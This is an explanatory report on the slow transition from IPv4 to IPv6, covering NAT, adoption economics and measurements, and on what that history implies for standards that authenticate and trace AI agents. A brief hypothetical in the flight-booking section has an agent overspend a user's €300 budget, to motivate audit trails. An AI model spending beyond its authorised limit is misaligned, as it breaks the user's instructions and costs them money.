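# Why internet standards are slow to be replaced, and what that means for identifying AI agents

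## Background: internet protocols, their replacement, and the identification of AI agents

A protocol is an agreed set of rules for how machines format messages, order them, and handle missing ones. Nearly everything online depends on the Internet Protocol (IP), which gives each message a source address and a destination address. Its fourth version, IPv4, dates from 1981. Engineers wrote a successor, IPv6, in the 1990s because they expected IPv4 addresses to run out, but in 2026 it carries only about half of the traffic to Google.

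An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions online towards a goal someone has set, such as buying a ticket or filling in a form. Engineers are now writing protocols that would let a website check which agent is contacting it, who runs the agent and on whose behalf it acts. Like IPv6, these protocols are difficult to introduce because many independent organisations have to adopt them and nobody can order them all to do so.

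### What a standard obliges anyone to do

Most of the internet's core protocols come from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open body dating from 1986 in which engineers take part as individuals. *A Mission Statement for the IETF* (Alvestrand, 2004) defines a "standard" narrowly, as an agreement that for someone who wants to do a certain thing, "this is the description of how to do it". The IETF does not require anyone to follow a standard and does not police those who say they do.

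Publishing a standard is therefore separate from deploying it. Each company decides for itself whether to deploy a protocol, as when a phone maker ships it in its phones or a bank turns it on in its servers. A company that ignores IPv6 breaks no IETF rule. Any pressure to adopt it comes from customers, laws, or another company that controls access to something the company needs.

An internet standard starts as an Internet-Draft, which anyone can post. In April 2026, *Internet Protocol Version 8 (IPv8)* (Thain, 2026) proposed a new version of IP this way. No IETF group backed it, but it appears on the same official website as the work of established committees. *The Internet Standards Process* (Salz and Bradner, 2026) stresses that drafts have no formal status. The IETF marks a draft as expired after six months without a change.

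An individual draft gains some weight when a working group, the IETF's basic committee, takes it over after a "call for adoption". The group then works towards rough consensus, which depends on whether it has dealt with the technical objections, not on the number of votes. According to the IETF's *New Participant Program Session 3*, a set of slides for newcomers, a hundred people in favour and five against might fall short of rough consensus, while five in favour and a hundred against might reach it. After a last call for comments, the draft goes to the Internet Engineering Steering Group, which can approve it as a Proposed Standard. That status usually requires neither a working implementation nor experience of running the protocol, so it is little evidence that the protocol is in use. Only the higher level, Internet Standard, requires both.

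*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how to apply existing login and permission standards to agents, and its history shows the early steps of standardization. By September 2026 WIMSE, a working group on the identity of software services, had adopted the individual draft and replaced it with one of its own. Adoption gave the group control of the wording but did not require any airline or bank to do anything.

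### IPv4, IPv6 and dual stack

An IPv4 address is 32 bits long, so there are about 4.3 billion (2³²) possible addresses. That was ample for a research network, but by 1990 the internet was doubling in size every year, and the IETF's proceedings that August included a forecast that one important class of addresses would run out in 1994. Stricter rationing delayed the shortage while the IETF chose a successor, IPv6, which changed as little as possible apart from lengthening addresses to 128 bits, enough for about 3.4 × 10³⁸ of them. The central pool of unused IPv4 addresses ran out at the start of 2011. By late 2024, some 20 billion devices were using about 3 billion IPv4 addresses, largely through network address translation (NAT), which lets many devices share one public address. APNIC's *The IPv6 transition* (2024) recounts this history from the standpoint of the registry that allocates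 addresses in the Asia-Pacific region.

A device with only IPv4 cannot talk directly to a device with only IPv6 because the two versions format the header differently. The header is the block of fields at the front of every packet of data. In IPv4, it has a 32-bit slot for the sender's address and another for the recipient's. If a phone with only an IPv6 address sends a packet to a server with only IPv4, the server's software cannot read the longer header and discards the packet. Even if a device in between delivered the contents, the server could not address its reply, because the phone's 128-bit address does not fit in a 32-bit slot. A translator between the two can swap one kind of address for the other, but somebody has to run it, and it needs its own IPv4 address.

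APNIC judges that no design with longer addresses could have avoided this. IPv4 already had an installed base (the equipment, software and habits built around an existing standard), and none of that equipment could read the longer addresses.

The plan for moving from IPv4 to IPv6 relied on dual stack, which Nordmark and Gilligan (2005), in *Basic Transition Mechanisms for IPv6 Hosts and Routers*, define as complete support for both protocols in the same machine. When a dual-stack laptop looks up a website in the domain name system, the internet's directory of names, it can ask for an "A" record, which holds an IPv4 address, and an "AAAA" record, which holds an IPv6 address. It then connects over a version that both it and the website support. Every network, device and application was to add IPv6 while keeping IPv4, then drop IPv4 later. The engineers meant to finish adding IPv6 before the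 free IPv4 addresses ran out.

That deadline mattered because a dual-stack machine, which runs both IPv4 and IPv6, still needs an IPv4 address, its own or a shared one, to reach anyone who has not moved to IPv6. Early adopters paid to run both protocols and still depended on scarce IPv4 addresses.

Expectations varied about how long IPv4 would remain in use alongside IPv6. In *Planning for Protocol Adoption and Subsequent Transitions*, a review for the board that oversees the internet's architecture, Thaler (2017) recalls a belief that every machine would acquire IPv6 and IPv4 could then be "quietly retired". In the first published plan, *IPv6 Transition Mechanisms*, Gilligan and Nordmark (1996) expected most machines to need compatibility with IPv4 "for a long time to come, and perhaps even indefinitely". They kept the sentence in the 2005 edition.

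### The 1983 switch to TCP/IP

The ARPANET, the US Defense Department's research network, had already replaced its basic protocol on a fixed date. Its original protocol, NCP, was inadequate for linking it to other kinds of network. Postel (1981), in *NCP/TCP transition plan*, laid out a move to TCP/IP, the pair of protocols the internet still uses, by 1 January 1983. He expected the network to have about 200 computers at the start of 1982 and 250 at the end. Each organisation had to begin converting its own machines by January 1982. In the meantime, many computers would run both protocols, and a few relay machines would pass files, mail and terminal sessions between computers that ran only NCP and those that ran only TCP/IP. In a projection he called speculative, Postel had 170 machines still running both protocols on 31 December 1982 and all 250 running only TCP/IP the next day.

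Engineers call an overnight replacement of this kind a flag day. The people who set the date for this one could enforce it because they also controlled the network's switches. Computers that failed to convert would lose access to the ARPANET (Internet Society, 2016), and the operators tested the cutoff beforehand. They had the switches reject all NCP traffic for four hours on 1 October 1982 and scheduled full-day repeats for November and December. BTW Media's *The flag day that changed authority* reconstructs these tests, and the untidy weeks that followed, from newsletters and surveys of the time.

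After the deadline, a site could keep using NCP only with an individual exception from the programme office. A list from 13 January 1983 shows 44 addresses or ports with temporary permission, 25 of them until 1 February and the last until May. When testers tried 328 addresses at the start of February, 183 accepted a terminal session over TCP. That count is a poor measure of compliance, because some of the other machines may have been switched off and 128 of the 328 addresses were outside the ARPANET. Still, the network needed extra months even though it had only a few hundred machines, a single sponsor and the means to cut off sites that had not switched.

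IPv6 never had a comparable flag day, when everyone switches protocols at once. Thaler writes that a flag day becomes impractical or even impossible once a large number of parties are involved, so the old and new protocols have to coexist. The drawback is that the longer they coexist, the more new equipment people may build on the old protocol.

### Public-key signatures

Much of the work on identifying agents relies on public-key signatures. The signer generates two linked keys, keeps one secret (the private key) and publishes the other (the public key). Software computes a signature from the message and the private key, and anyone who has the message, the signature and the public key can check that they match. In RSA, an older scheme still in wide use, the public key is a pair of numbers, n and e, and the private key is a number d. In simplified form, the method converts the message to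 a number h and computes the signature s = hᵈ mod n, the remainder when hᵈ is divided by n. The checker computes sᵉ mod n and confirms that the result is h. For example, if n = 33, e = 3, d = 7 and h = 4, the signature is 16, because 4⁷ is 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 16. The checker then computes 16³, which is 4,096 and leaves a remainder of 4, matching h. In practice n commonly has more than six hundred digits, and no published method can recover d from the public key in a practical time on today's computers. If someone alters the message, h changes and the check fails. A successful check proves only that someone with the private key signed this exact message. It does not identify that person, and a thief with a copy of the key can sign as well as its owner.

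### An agent books a flight

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a flight from Lisbon to Oslo for under €300. The company that runs the agent service is the agent operator. The airline's website, which receives the agent's web requests, is the site. Those requests could equally have come from a person's browser, a program copying fares, or a fraudster with stolen card numbers.

**Authenticating** a request means checking that it comes from the holder of a particular key. The agent's software signs each request, and the airline obtains the public key and uses it to check the signature. The IETF's Web Bot Auth working group is writing a standard way for automated clients to do this. The weaker alternative is for the client to give its name in a line of text, which is weaker because any client can give any name.

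**Identifying** an agent means establishing which operator and which user are behind the request. An operator can show that a key is its own by publishing it at a web address it controls. This does not identify the user. The operator's signature does not contain a passenger's name, which the airline needs to issue a ticket but hardly needs to answer a fare search. Even "which agent" can mean several things. Flanagan (2026) observes in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, written after the IETF's meeting in San Francisco, that engineers have often been imprecise about the difference between a piece of software and one running copy of it. If the agent starts a second agent to compare fares, it is not obvious which of them the airline needs to know about.

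Neither a valid signature nor a name shows whether the agent is authorised to spend the money. Authorisation here depends on delegation, the passing of limited authority from a user to an agent or from one agent to another. Flanagan argues that knowing which software is calling helps very little in deciding whether to allow the request. An agent can also prove its authority to buy without disclosing who gave it.

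Now suppose the ticket turns out to have cost €420. **Tracing** means working out afterwards who authorised an action and which systems carried it out. The operator may have recorded the user's instruction, the fare-comparison service a query, the airline a sale and the card company a payment. To join these records into an audit trail, an investigator needs a reference that links them and some assurance that nobody has edited them. Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, asked the IETF for a session on the difficulty of holding agents to account when they act across several services and organisations. A related individual draft, *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), aims to reconstruct the chain "from user intent to execution", including delegations that change along the way.

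Flanagan considers liability perhaps the most compelling reason to identify agents, and one of her examples is an agent that overspends a travel budget. She also worries about how much the records could reveal. A record detailed enough to settle a dispute over €120 might also show that the passenger has a medical condition, or was flying to a job interview without her employer's knowledge.

### Why the IPv6 record bears on agents

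Thaler writes that a transition is easiest when an organisation gains from changing even if no others do. More often, the benefits exceed the costs only after a significant number of others have changed too, so each organisation has an incentive to wait. This is due to a network effect, in which a standard becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. APNIC describes the result for IPv6 as a circle. Application writers saw no point in supporting it until computers did, computer makers saw no point until internet providers carried it, and providers saw no point until computers or applications would use it.

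Agent operators and sites can face the same problem that slowed IPv6. An operator gains nothing from signing its requests to a site that never checks signatures, and a site learns little from checking them while most agents arrive unsigned. The number of parties who must adopt a change depends on the job. One operator and one airline can benefit from signatures even if nobody else uses them, but an audit trail needs usable records from every organisation along the path, so it will have a gap if the fare-comparison service keeps none. Tracing should therefore suffer most from this problem, and authentication least.

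Agent signatures also differ from IPv6 in how they can be introduced. IPv6 had to displace IPv4, which still worked and could not communicate with it. A signature travels inside an ordinary web request, and a site that has no use for it can ignore it and still answer, so nobody has to pay to run two networks. But unsigned agents also keep working wherever sites still admit them, so an operator whose agents already get in has little reason to start signing soon.

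## Why networks put off IPv6

### How far IPv6 has spread

Estimates of IPv6 use in 2026 run from about 8% to just over 50%, mostly because they count different things. The best-known figure, on Google's *Statistics* page, is the percentage of users who reach Google over IPv6. *18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority* (Ford, 2026) reports that this figure first passed half on 28 March 2026, at 50.10%. It had reached 49.56% on 21 June 2025. Both dates were Saturdays. Company networks have been slower to adopt IPv6 than home and mobile networks, so the figure probably rises when people are not at work.

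APNIC, the Asia-Pacific address registry, reaches a wider group of users through online adverts. *How We Measure* (Huston, 2025) explains the method. The adverts appear 25 to 30 million times a day, and a script in each one makes the viewer's browser fetch a few small files from APNIC's servers. One file is available only over IPv6, another only over IPv4, and a third over both. A user whose browser fetches the IPv6-only file counts as "capable" of IPv6. The third file shows which protocol the browser uses when both are available. Browsers generally give IPv6 a head start of about 50 milliseconds, so a capable user connects over IPv4 mainly when the IPv6 route is slower.

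Google places the adverts where they earn the most, which changes from day to day, so APNIC weights each country's result by its number of internet users. APNIC's *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026) reported a worldwide capability of 42% on 23 April. APNIC's results for individual countries largely agree with Google's, and it thinks the weighting explains most of the gap between their global figures. The Internet Society's average of four trackers (APNIC, Cloudflare, Facebook and Google) was 43% this spring.

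IPv6 adoption varies far more between countries than between trackers. Ford puts it at 73% in France, 72% in India and 65% in Saudi Arabia, but 17% in Italy, 10% in Spain and 4% in Egypt. Brazil reached 60% on 28 October 2026 by APNIC's count, according to Telecompaper's *Brazil achieves milestone as 60% of internet users adopt IPv6*.

A user who has IPv6 may still send most of their traffic over IPv4. China blocks Google, so neither Google's chart nor APNIC's adverts cover it well, but it publishes its own figures for users and traffic. 宫 (2026) reports them for the Xinhua news agency in *我国IPv6活跃用户数达8.69亿* ("China's active IPv6 users reach 869 million"). In December 2025, 77% of the country's internet users were active on IPv6, but six months later IPv6 carried less than 35% of all network traffic. Its share of traffic at the end of 2025 was about 71% on mobile networks and 32% on fixed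 lines.

*Towards a Non-Binary View of IPv6 Adoption* (Thottungal Valapu and Heidemann, 2025) reports nine months of traffic at five Los Angeles homes that had both IPv4 and IPv6. IPv6 carried 7% of the bytes at one home and 68% at another. Netflix and Apple often dominated traffic on days with a lot of IPv6, while Zoom and Twitch dominated on days with very little. One home's IPv6 share fell when its residents left for spring break, which suggests that people generate most of the IPv6 traffic and that devices left running in the background rely more on IPv4. Five homes in one city are a tiny sample, and the researchers saw only part of the traffic at two of them, but the recordings show that a single popular service can change a home's IPv6 share substantially.

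The lowest figures come from exchange points, where networks hand traffic to one another. IPv6 makes up about 8% of traffic at the Amsterdam exchange, one of the world's largest. *More than half of google traffic is now ipv6* (Bush, 2026), a message to a mailing list for African network operators, gives about 10% for Seattle's exchange and attributes Google's figure to "us humans looking at youtube". But exchanges undercount IPv6 because they miss traffic from large content companies, which were among the first to adopt it. As Jordi Palet pointed out in a comment under APNIC's article, these companies keep copies of popular videos inside access providers' networks, so a video may cross an exchange once although thousands of people watch it.

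Websites have been slower to adopt IPv6 than their visitors. Common Crawl's *Is one vantage point enough?* (2026) reported that 31.7% of the top million web hosts worked over IPv6 from all five of its test locations. A site that answers over IPv6 may still load fonts, adverts or scripts from a server that has only IPv4. Thottungal Valapu and Heidemann opened the 100,000 most popular sites in an automated browser and followed links within each one. Of the roughly 82,000 sites that loaded, 42% had IPv6, but only 12.6% worked completely without IPv4.

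### When switching pays

Economists explained in the 1980s why users may be slow to leave an old standard. Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro (1986) found that in markets with network effects, whether users adopt a new technology depends on whether somebody owns it, because an owner will spend money to win early users and recover the money later. Nobody owns IPv6 in that sense, so no company stood to profit from paying the first networks to adopt it.

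Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner (1985) found that an industry can get stuck on an inferior standard if its firms are unsure of one another's preferences. Each firm may wait for the others to move, even though all of them would gain from switching together. Economists call this excess inertia. It does not happen when all the firms have the same preferences and know it, because each can count on the others to follow.

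A small model shows how it works. Suppose that all networks are alike and that each one decides whether to add IPv6. The model needs five quantities:

- s is the stand-alone benefit, which a network gets even if no other network adopts.
- n is the network benefit, the extra gain once every other network has adopted.
- x is the share of networks that have adopted so far.
- c is the cost of adopting.
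- w is what a workaround such as NAT is worth to a network that stays with IPv4.

A network adopts when

s + n·x − c > w

which is the same as x > (w + c − s)/n. The right-hand side is the tipping share. While fewer networks than that have adopted, none of the others gains by joining them. Above it, all of them do.

If c = 10, s = 2 and n = 12, in arbitrary units, and there is no workaround (w = 0), the tipping share is 8/12, or two thirds. When 30% of networks have adopted, the next one would get 2 + 3.6 − 10 = −4.4, so it doesn't adopt. If all of them adopted, each would get 2 + 12 − 10 = 4 instead of nothing. A workaround worth 3 raises the tipping share to 11/12. The networks would still do better if they all adopted, with 4 each instead of 3, but nearly all of them must adopt before the next one gains by adopting. If the workaround is worth 5, the tipping share is 13/12, so a network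 does better with the workaround even if all the others adopt.

In all three cases, an outsider would see that hardly anyone adopts, but the causes differ. When w is 0 or 3, the networks suffer from excess inertia and would gain if someone could coordinate them. When w is 5, they get 5 by staying and would get only 4 by moving, so staying is in their own interest and there is no coordination failure.

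Networks also put off IPv6 because they could expect to pay less if they adopted it later. In a study for the OECD, *The Economics of the Transition to Internet Protocol version 6 (IPv6)*, Forman (2014) uses a standard model in which adoption requires that the benefits exceed the costs and that adopting now is better than adopting at any later date. IPv6 tended to fail the second condition as well as the first. Early adopters ran into unsolved faults and had trouble finding engineers with the right skills.

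### Why dual stack weakens the network effect

The example sets n at 12, larger than any other quantity in the model, but the real value for IPv6 is much smaller. A messaging app becomes more useful with each friend who joins because it can only reach people who have joined. A network that adds IPv6 alongside IPv4 can already reach everyone over IPv4, so when another network adds IPv6 too, the first mostly gains a second way to reach the same people.

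Ignoring IPv6 also doesn't cut a network off from any of the networks that have adopted it, because the adopters keep IPv4 running. The adopters maintain two sets of addresses and firewall rules and fix whatever breaks between the two protocols, so networks that stay on IPv4 get this compatibility without doing the extra work.

Forman points out that the main benefit comes only at the end, when so few IPv4-only networks remain that the others can turn IPv4 off. Dual stack brings little relief at 50% adoption and not much more at 80%, whereas a video game console becomes steadily more useful with each new game. In the model, n·x would then be close to zero over most of the range and jump as x approaches 1. The last networks to move have unusual influence, and they probably have the least to gain.

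If n is close to zero, other networks' decisions hardly matter, and a network adopts IPv6 when s − c > w. Networks differ in practice, so this predicts uneven adoption. Those that urgently need addresses adopt early, whatever their neighbours do, and those that don't may never start.

### A competition between standards

In *The Hidden Standards War*, Kuerbis and Mueller (2019) found a patchwork of this kind. They object to the word "migration" because they think it implies an organised move with a sponsor and a timetable. They describe IPv4 and IPv6 as competitors, with each operator picking whichever it finds more efficient. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's names and addresses, partly funded the paper but did not control its content.

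Kuerbis and Mueller start from what it costs a network to grow. A network that grows on IPv4 must buy more addresses from other holders, at a rising price, and more equipment for sharing them. A network that deploys IPv6 pays once for equipment and training and keeps paying to stay compatible with IPv4, but its new addresses cost next to nothing. An operator that expects to grow compares the two totals. One that doesn't expect to grow doesn't need more addresses and, they argue, has no incentive at all to deploy IPv6.

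They assessed actual adoption using APNIC's measurements of IPv6 capability in 215 countries and territories in 2015, 2016 and 2017. Because those measurements relied on a single advertising platform, they compared the 2016 results with those of Akamai, a large content delivery network, and found a correlation of 0.96. They treated anything up to 5% as noise. By that standard, 169 of the 215, or 79%, had no appreciable IPv6 in any of the three years. It was growing in another 26 and had levelled off in 18, including Belgium, at 59%. In the remaining two, Liberia and Singapore, it rose and fell.

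IPv6 capability varied even more between operators than between countries. Among the four biggest networks in a single country, it could range from zero to 80%. In Belgium, two of the four had levelled off at about 75% while another had none. If one operator's adoption of IPv6 put pressure on its rivals, they should have followed, but in many markets they did not. The study also found no evidence that IPv6 gave an operator a competitive advantage. Kuerbis and Mueller conclude that deployment is "not a coordination game", except perhaps at the very end.

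The study also looked for national characteristics that correlate with IPv6 capability, and found that richer countries tended to have more of it, with a correlation of 0.499 between capability and income per head. Income therefore explains about a quarter of the variation (the square of the correlation), not nearly half, as the study states. India, with 72% IPv6 today and a low income per head, is a large exception. The comparison of operators within one market is better evidence for the argument, since those operators face the same national conditions.

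T-Mobile USA is an example of a network that gains from IPv6. It added nearly 42 million subscribers between 2012 and 2018, and its own modelling suggested that moving them to IPv6 could halve the cost of sharing IPv4 addresses. It ran only IPv6 between its phones and its core network, and translated traffic at the network's edge when it was bound for IPv4-only sites, so it didn't have to pay for two parallel networks. By contrast, Kuerbis and Mueller modelled a company network with 10,000 users, growing by 2% a year, that would save almost nothing by deploying IPv6. It would need perhaps 1,000 to 1,500 more IPv4 addresses over 15 years whether or not it did so.

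T-Mobile did depend somewhat on others. The big content providers that turned on IPv6 in 2012 accounted for 60–70% of its traffic, and without them it would have had to translate nearly all of it. The network effect is therefore weak but not zero, and Kuerbis and Mueller include it in their cost model, where an adopter's expenses fall as more of its traffic moves to IPv6.

### Access providers, content providers and developers

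Kuerbis and Mueller studied only network operators. Guérin's *Network Technology Adoption* (2018) summarises about a decade of work with colleagues on the other groups whose decisions affected IPv6, and waiting plays a much larger part in that account.

Access providers, the companies that connect homes and phones, care about the price of IPv4 addresses and the cost of upgrading, and IPv6 appeals to them more when more content is available over it. Content providers want enough visitors with IPv6 to justify the work, and a connection at least as good as over IPv4. Developers of equipment and software want enough orders from access and content providers to cover development costs. The public has little direct influence because most people don't know or care which protocol they are using.

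Guérin calls the years from 1995 to 2009 "stagnation". While IPv4 addresses were still plentiful, each group waited for the others to act, and there were so few orders that developers had little reason to fix slow IPv6 routers and faulty operating systems. When Guérin's group tested connections from the United States in 2009, barely 40% of websites were reachable over IPv6 with the same quality as over IPv4. Of the roughly 23,000 networks that announced IPv4 routes that year, 515 announced IPv6 routes.

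The circular dependency began to weaken when IPv4 addresses became scarce, governments issued mandates and the technology improved. By 2013, 80% of sites had equal quality over IPv6 and IPv4, and 2,419 of about 34,000 networks announced IPv6. Guérin dates the acceleration from 2011, the year the central pool of IPv4 addresses ran out. T-Mobile's experience suggests that developers' decisions could still affect operators after that. Its IPv6 capability dipped in late 2015, and the person Kuerbis and Mueller interviewed thought the cause was a promotion for an iPhone that supported only IPv4 on its network.

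Guérin's group also studied which features of a protocol go with success. They recorded whether each of about 250 sampled IETF standards had spread widely among its intended users, then fitted a statistical model relating that outcome to the standard's characteristics. For protocols of IPv6's type, three features lowered the odds of success: incompatibility with an existing rival, the need for adoption across the whole internet, and the need to change other protocols. IPv6 has all three, and its estimated chance of success was 1.5%, compared with 75% for a similar protocol with none of them.

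The 1.5% figure is rough, because the sample was small and the researchers had to judge for themselves what counted as success. They also fitted the model long after the IETF had designed IPv6, so the figure was not really a forecast. The model is more useful for ranking obstacles. Guérin notes that removing the need to change other protocols would have helped most, but longer addresses probably made this impossible.

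### Coordination failure or sensible delay

Guérin describes parties waiting for one another, while Kuerbis and Mueller describe operators who decide alone. The two accounts are fairly compatible if one considers the periods and parties separately. Before 2011, no developer, access provider or website could do much with IPv6 unless the others acted too. Once the largest content companies and most phones supported it, an operator that badly needed addresses could adopt it without waiting for its rivals. Kuerbis and Mueller's data come from this later period.

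Strictly speaking, excess inertia requires that everyone would gain from moving together, which is doubtful even for the early years of IPv6. If all networks had adopted IPv6 in 2000, they would have paid immediately for addresses that most of them did not need for another decade. They would have benefited only after 2011, when they could have dropped IPv4 instead of competing for the remaining IPv4 addresses. A planner with a long horizon might have accepted that trade-off, but an operator with a yearly budget had reason to refuse it.

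Networks today have different interests in moving to IPv6. A fast-growing mobile operator would gain if everyone moved, because it could then scrap its translators. A company with enough IPv4 addresses and a lot of old software would pay for the change and get little in return. Better coordination would not give that company a reason to move. The mobile operator would have to compensate it, and nobody has a practical way to arrange such payments among tens of thousands of independent networks.

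Delaying IPv6 can make sense for one network and still harm others. Forman notes that sharing addresses breaks some applications and makes new ones more expensive to develop. Much of that burden falls on software developers and users, not on the operator that chose to share. In the model, w measures the workaround's value to the network that uses it and leaves out the harm to everyone else.

Some of the delay occurs because adopting IPv6 takes a little work, which is enough to stop people when the benefit is close to zero. In a 2026 talk on their research, Thottungal Valapu and Heidemann compared two Amazon services that both gained IPv6 in 2016. CloudFront, which delivers web content, turns it on automatically, and 71% of the customer addresses they examined there were ready for IPv6. Customers of S3, a storage service, have to change the web addresses they use, and only 0.4% were ready.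 The two services have different uses, so the default may not explain the whole gap. But the researchers also found that, among about 2,400 customers that used both Amazon and its rival Cloudflare, customers tended to have more IPv6 at Cloudflare.

Defaults also explain much of the recent growth among websites. CircleID's *IPv6 Growth Remains Concentrated Among Major Infrastructure Providers* reports that 54% of 5.34 million web hosts surveyed in August 2026 supported both IPv4 and IPv6, up from 41% in January 2022. Much of the increase came from large hosting and delivery companies that supply IPv6 without the site's owner having to choose it. For those owners c is practically zero, and they may not know they have adopted IPv6.

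### Whether IPv6 has failed

APNIC argues that operators who had already invested in IPv4 naturally tried to get a return on that money, while newer companies often found it cheaper to build on IPv6 from the start, as Reliance Jio did with its mobile network in India. The internet has no central command, so uneven progress is to be expected. APNIC therefore rejects some engineers' view that three decades of partial adoption prove a systemic failure. It adds that people who say IPv4 works fine overlook the layers of address sharing that now keep it working.

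The growth since 2012 supports this view. IPv6 went from under 1% of Google's users that year to about half in 2026, although no authority could order the change worldwide. Much of the growth happened in places that had seemed unlikely to change. Kuerbis and Mueller, for example, listed China among the countries with no appreciable deployment, although they warned that their data for it were inconclusive. Singh, a doctoral researcher at the University of Utah who studies the outside services that web pages depend on, takes a middle position, writing that the web's transition "is not failing, but it is uneven".

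The original plan was for networks to finish adding IPv6 before the free IPv4 addresses ran out, which happened in 2011. In March 2014, just over 3% of Google's users had IPv6. Huston, who works for APNIC and has measured the transition for many years, writes that few people predicted it would still be under way after 30 years.

By APNIC's count, worldwide IPv6 capability rose from about 18% in 2018 to 42% in April 2026, or roughly 3 percentage points a year. At that pace, it would reach 100% in about 2045. Kuerbis and Mueller advised engineers in 2019 to plan for 20 years of a mixed IPv4 and IPv6 internet, which now looks slightly optimistic. They also doubted that IPv4 would disappear even then, because a provider that needs it for only a little traffic can keep it running cheaply.

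Much of the dispute over IPv6 is about what it was for. It lets large networks keep growing, and hundreds of millions of people use it daily without noticing, but it has not yet replaced IPv4. A network that turned off IPv4 today, with no translator, would lose access to 58% of the most popular websites entirely and to parts of another 30%.

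## How workarounds for IPv4 became permanent

Networks could put off IPv6 because they found ways to connect more devices with the IPv4 addresses they already had. The most important is network address translation (NAT). The 1993 paper *Extending the IP Internet Through Address Reuse* proposed NAT as temporary relief while engineers worked out larger solutions.

### Network address translation

A home usually has one public IPv4 address, which its router uses. The router gives each device a private address that works only inside the home, so millions of homes can use the same private addresses. The router tells the devices' connections apart by port, a 16-bit number that a device assigns to each connection. Every packet carries the sender's port as well as its address.

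Suppose a laptop and a phone both connect to the same website and both happen to choose port 51000. The router keeps a table like this one:

| Device | Private address and port | Public address and port |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 192.168.1.10, port 51000 | 203.0.113.5, port 40001 |
| Phone | 192.168.1.11, port 51000 | 203.0.113.5, port 40002 |

For the laptop, the steps are:

1. The laptop sends a packet from 192.168.1.10, port 51000.
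2. The router picks a free public port, 40001, and adds a row to the table.
3. It replaces the sender's address and port with 203.0.113.5 and 40001, then forwards the packet.
4. The website replies to 203.0.113.5, port 40001.
5. The router finds port 40001 in the table, puts the laptop's private address and port back, and delivers the reply.

When the connection has been quiet for a while, the router deletes the row and can use the port again.

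Neither the website nor the laptop needs new software for this, which the 1993 paper called the "huge advantage" of the design. A household that installs NAT can connect a tenth device the same day, whatever anyone else does. In the tipping-share model, the value of the workaround, w, doesn't depend on how many others have adopted it. APNIC also sees this independence as NAT's advantage over IPv6.

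### Carrier-grade NAT

Carrier-grade NAT repeats the translation inside the internet provider's network. The provider gives each home router a non-public address, and a larger machine translates the traffic of many customers to one public address. A single address may then represent hundreds or even thousands of users, Giotsas and Fayed write in *One IP address, many users*, an article on measurements by Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites. There are 65,536 port numbers, so a provider that reserves 1,000 for each customer can fit about 64 customers on an address. It can fit more if it hands out ports only while customers are using them.

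The provider can therefore keep signing up customers without buying an address for each one. This mattered most for mobile networks. When smartphones arrived in the late 2000s, running both protocols on 3G equipment was too expensive, so operators connected the first wave of phones over IPv4 and soon put them behind NAT. 4G removed the extra cost, but by then the free addresses were nearly gone. Europol's *Carrier-Grade Network Address Translation (CGN) and the Going Dark Problem* (2017), a note from the EU's police agency to national governments, cites a 2016 survey of 70 fixed-line providers in which 38% had carrier-grade NAT and another 12% planned to install it. The same research found that 95% of mobile providers used it.

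### What NAT breaks

A router with NAT can deliver a packet only if the table has a row for it, and a row normally appears when a device inside sends something out. If a friend's computer tries to open a connection to the laptop, the router finds no matching row and discards the packet. The owner of a home router can add a permanent row by hand, but a customer behind carrier-grade NAT usually has no access to the provider's table. Games, video calls and home storage devices therefore often rely on an outside server that both sides can contact. Discarding unexpected packets also protects badly secured devices in the home from some attacks.

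Other programs fail because they write an address inside the message as well as in the header. One example is FTP, an old file-transfer protocol. *Traditional IP Network Address Translator (Traditional NAT)* (Srisuresh and Egevang, 2001) explains that the translator has to find and correct that inner address, which it can't do if the message is encrypted and it has no key. It also says that NAT takes away the "end-to-end significance" of an address, which means the address on a packet no longer belongs to one device for the whole journey.

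The IETF made some of this worse by refusing for years to standardise how NAT should behave. APNIC suggests that many participants feared a standard would legitimise NAT. Manufacturers implemented NAT anyway, each in its own way, so an application that needs more than a simple connection to a server has to work out which kind of NAT is in its path.

### Buying and renting addresses

A network that can't fit more users onto its addresses can buy more from another holder. Prices rose steeply in 2021, then fell back, and in 2024 most addresses sold for $30 to $40. APNIC interprets the stable price as a sign that supply had caught up with demand, because of NAT and because IPv6 had moved users off the IPv4 network.

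Sharing also lowers the cost of addresses per customer. If 64 customers share an address that cost $35, the provider has a one-time cost of about 55 cents per customer, plus the cost of the translation equipment. That is too little to make a provider that is hardly growing change protocols.

Since February 2024, Amazon's cloud business has charged customers half a US cent per hour for every public IPv4 address. That is about $44 a year, which is more than most addresses cost to buy outright in 2024. A customer with 1,000 servers would pay nearly $44,000 a year to give each one a public IPv4 address. It could avoid most of that by moving the servers to IPv6 or by putting them behind a few shared IPv4 addresses, so the charge does not necessarily lead customers to adopt IPv6.

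### Phones without IPv4

Operators such as T-Mobile USA, whose phones have only IPv6, use two techniques, NAT64 and DNS64, to reach websites that have only IPv4:

1. The phone asks the operator's name server for the website's IPv6 address.
2. The website has only an IPv4 address, say 198.51.100.7. The name server (DNS64) makes up an IPv6 address by putting those 32 bits after a fixed prefix, which gives 64:ff9b::c633:6407. The last two groups are the IPv4 address in hexadecimal.
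3. The phone sends its packet to that address, and the network passes everything with the prefix to a translator (NAT64).
4. The translator reads the IPv4 address from the last 32 bits, rewrites the packet as IPv4 and sends it from a public IPv4 address that many phones share. It keeps a table for the replies, as a home router does.

This doesn't work for an app that can only open IPv4 connections, or for one that never looks up a name, perhaps because its programmer typed in an IPv4 address. Another technique, 464XLAT, handles these apps by putting a second translator on the phone. The app sends an IPv4 packet, the phone turns it into IPv6, and the operator's NAT64 turns it back into IPv4.

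These translators help IPv6 spread, but they also keep IPv4 in use. The operator still needs a pool of IPv4 addresses, and an IPv4-only website loses no visitors by not adding IPv6.

### Whether the transition needs to finish

Geoff Huston of APNIC argues that these techniques, together with changes in how companies deliver content, have altered what an address is for. In the original design, every device had a unique, lasting address that any other device could use to find it. Today a phone or laptop mostly starts its own connections to servers, so a temporary, shared address is enough.

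Websites can share addresses too. When a browser opens an encrypted connection, it sends the name of the requested site, which lets one server host a very large number of sites at a single address. The browser then checks that the server has a valid certificate for that name. Content delivery networks keep copies of popular material near users, and the domain name system directs each user to a suitable copy. Users and publishers both depend on the name, and neither has much reason to care which version of IP carries the data.

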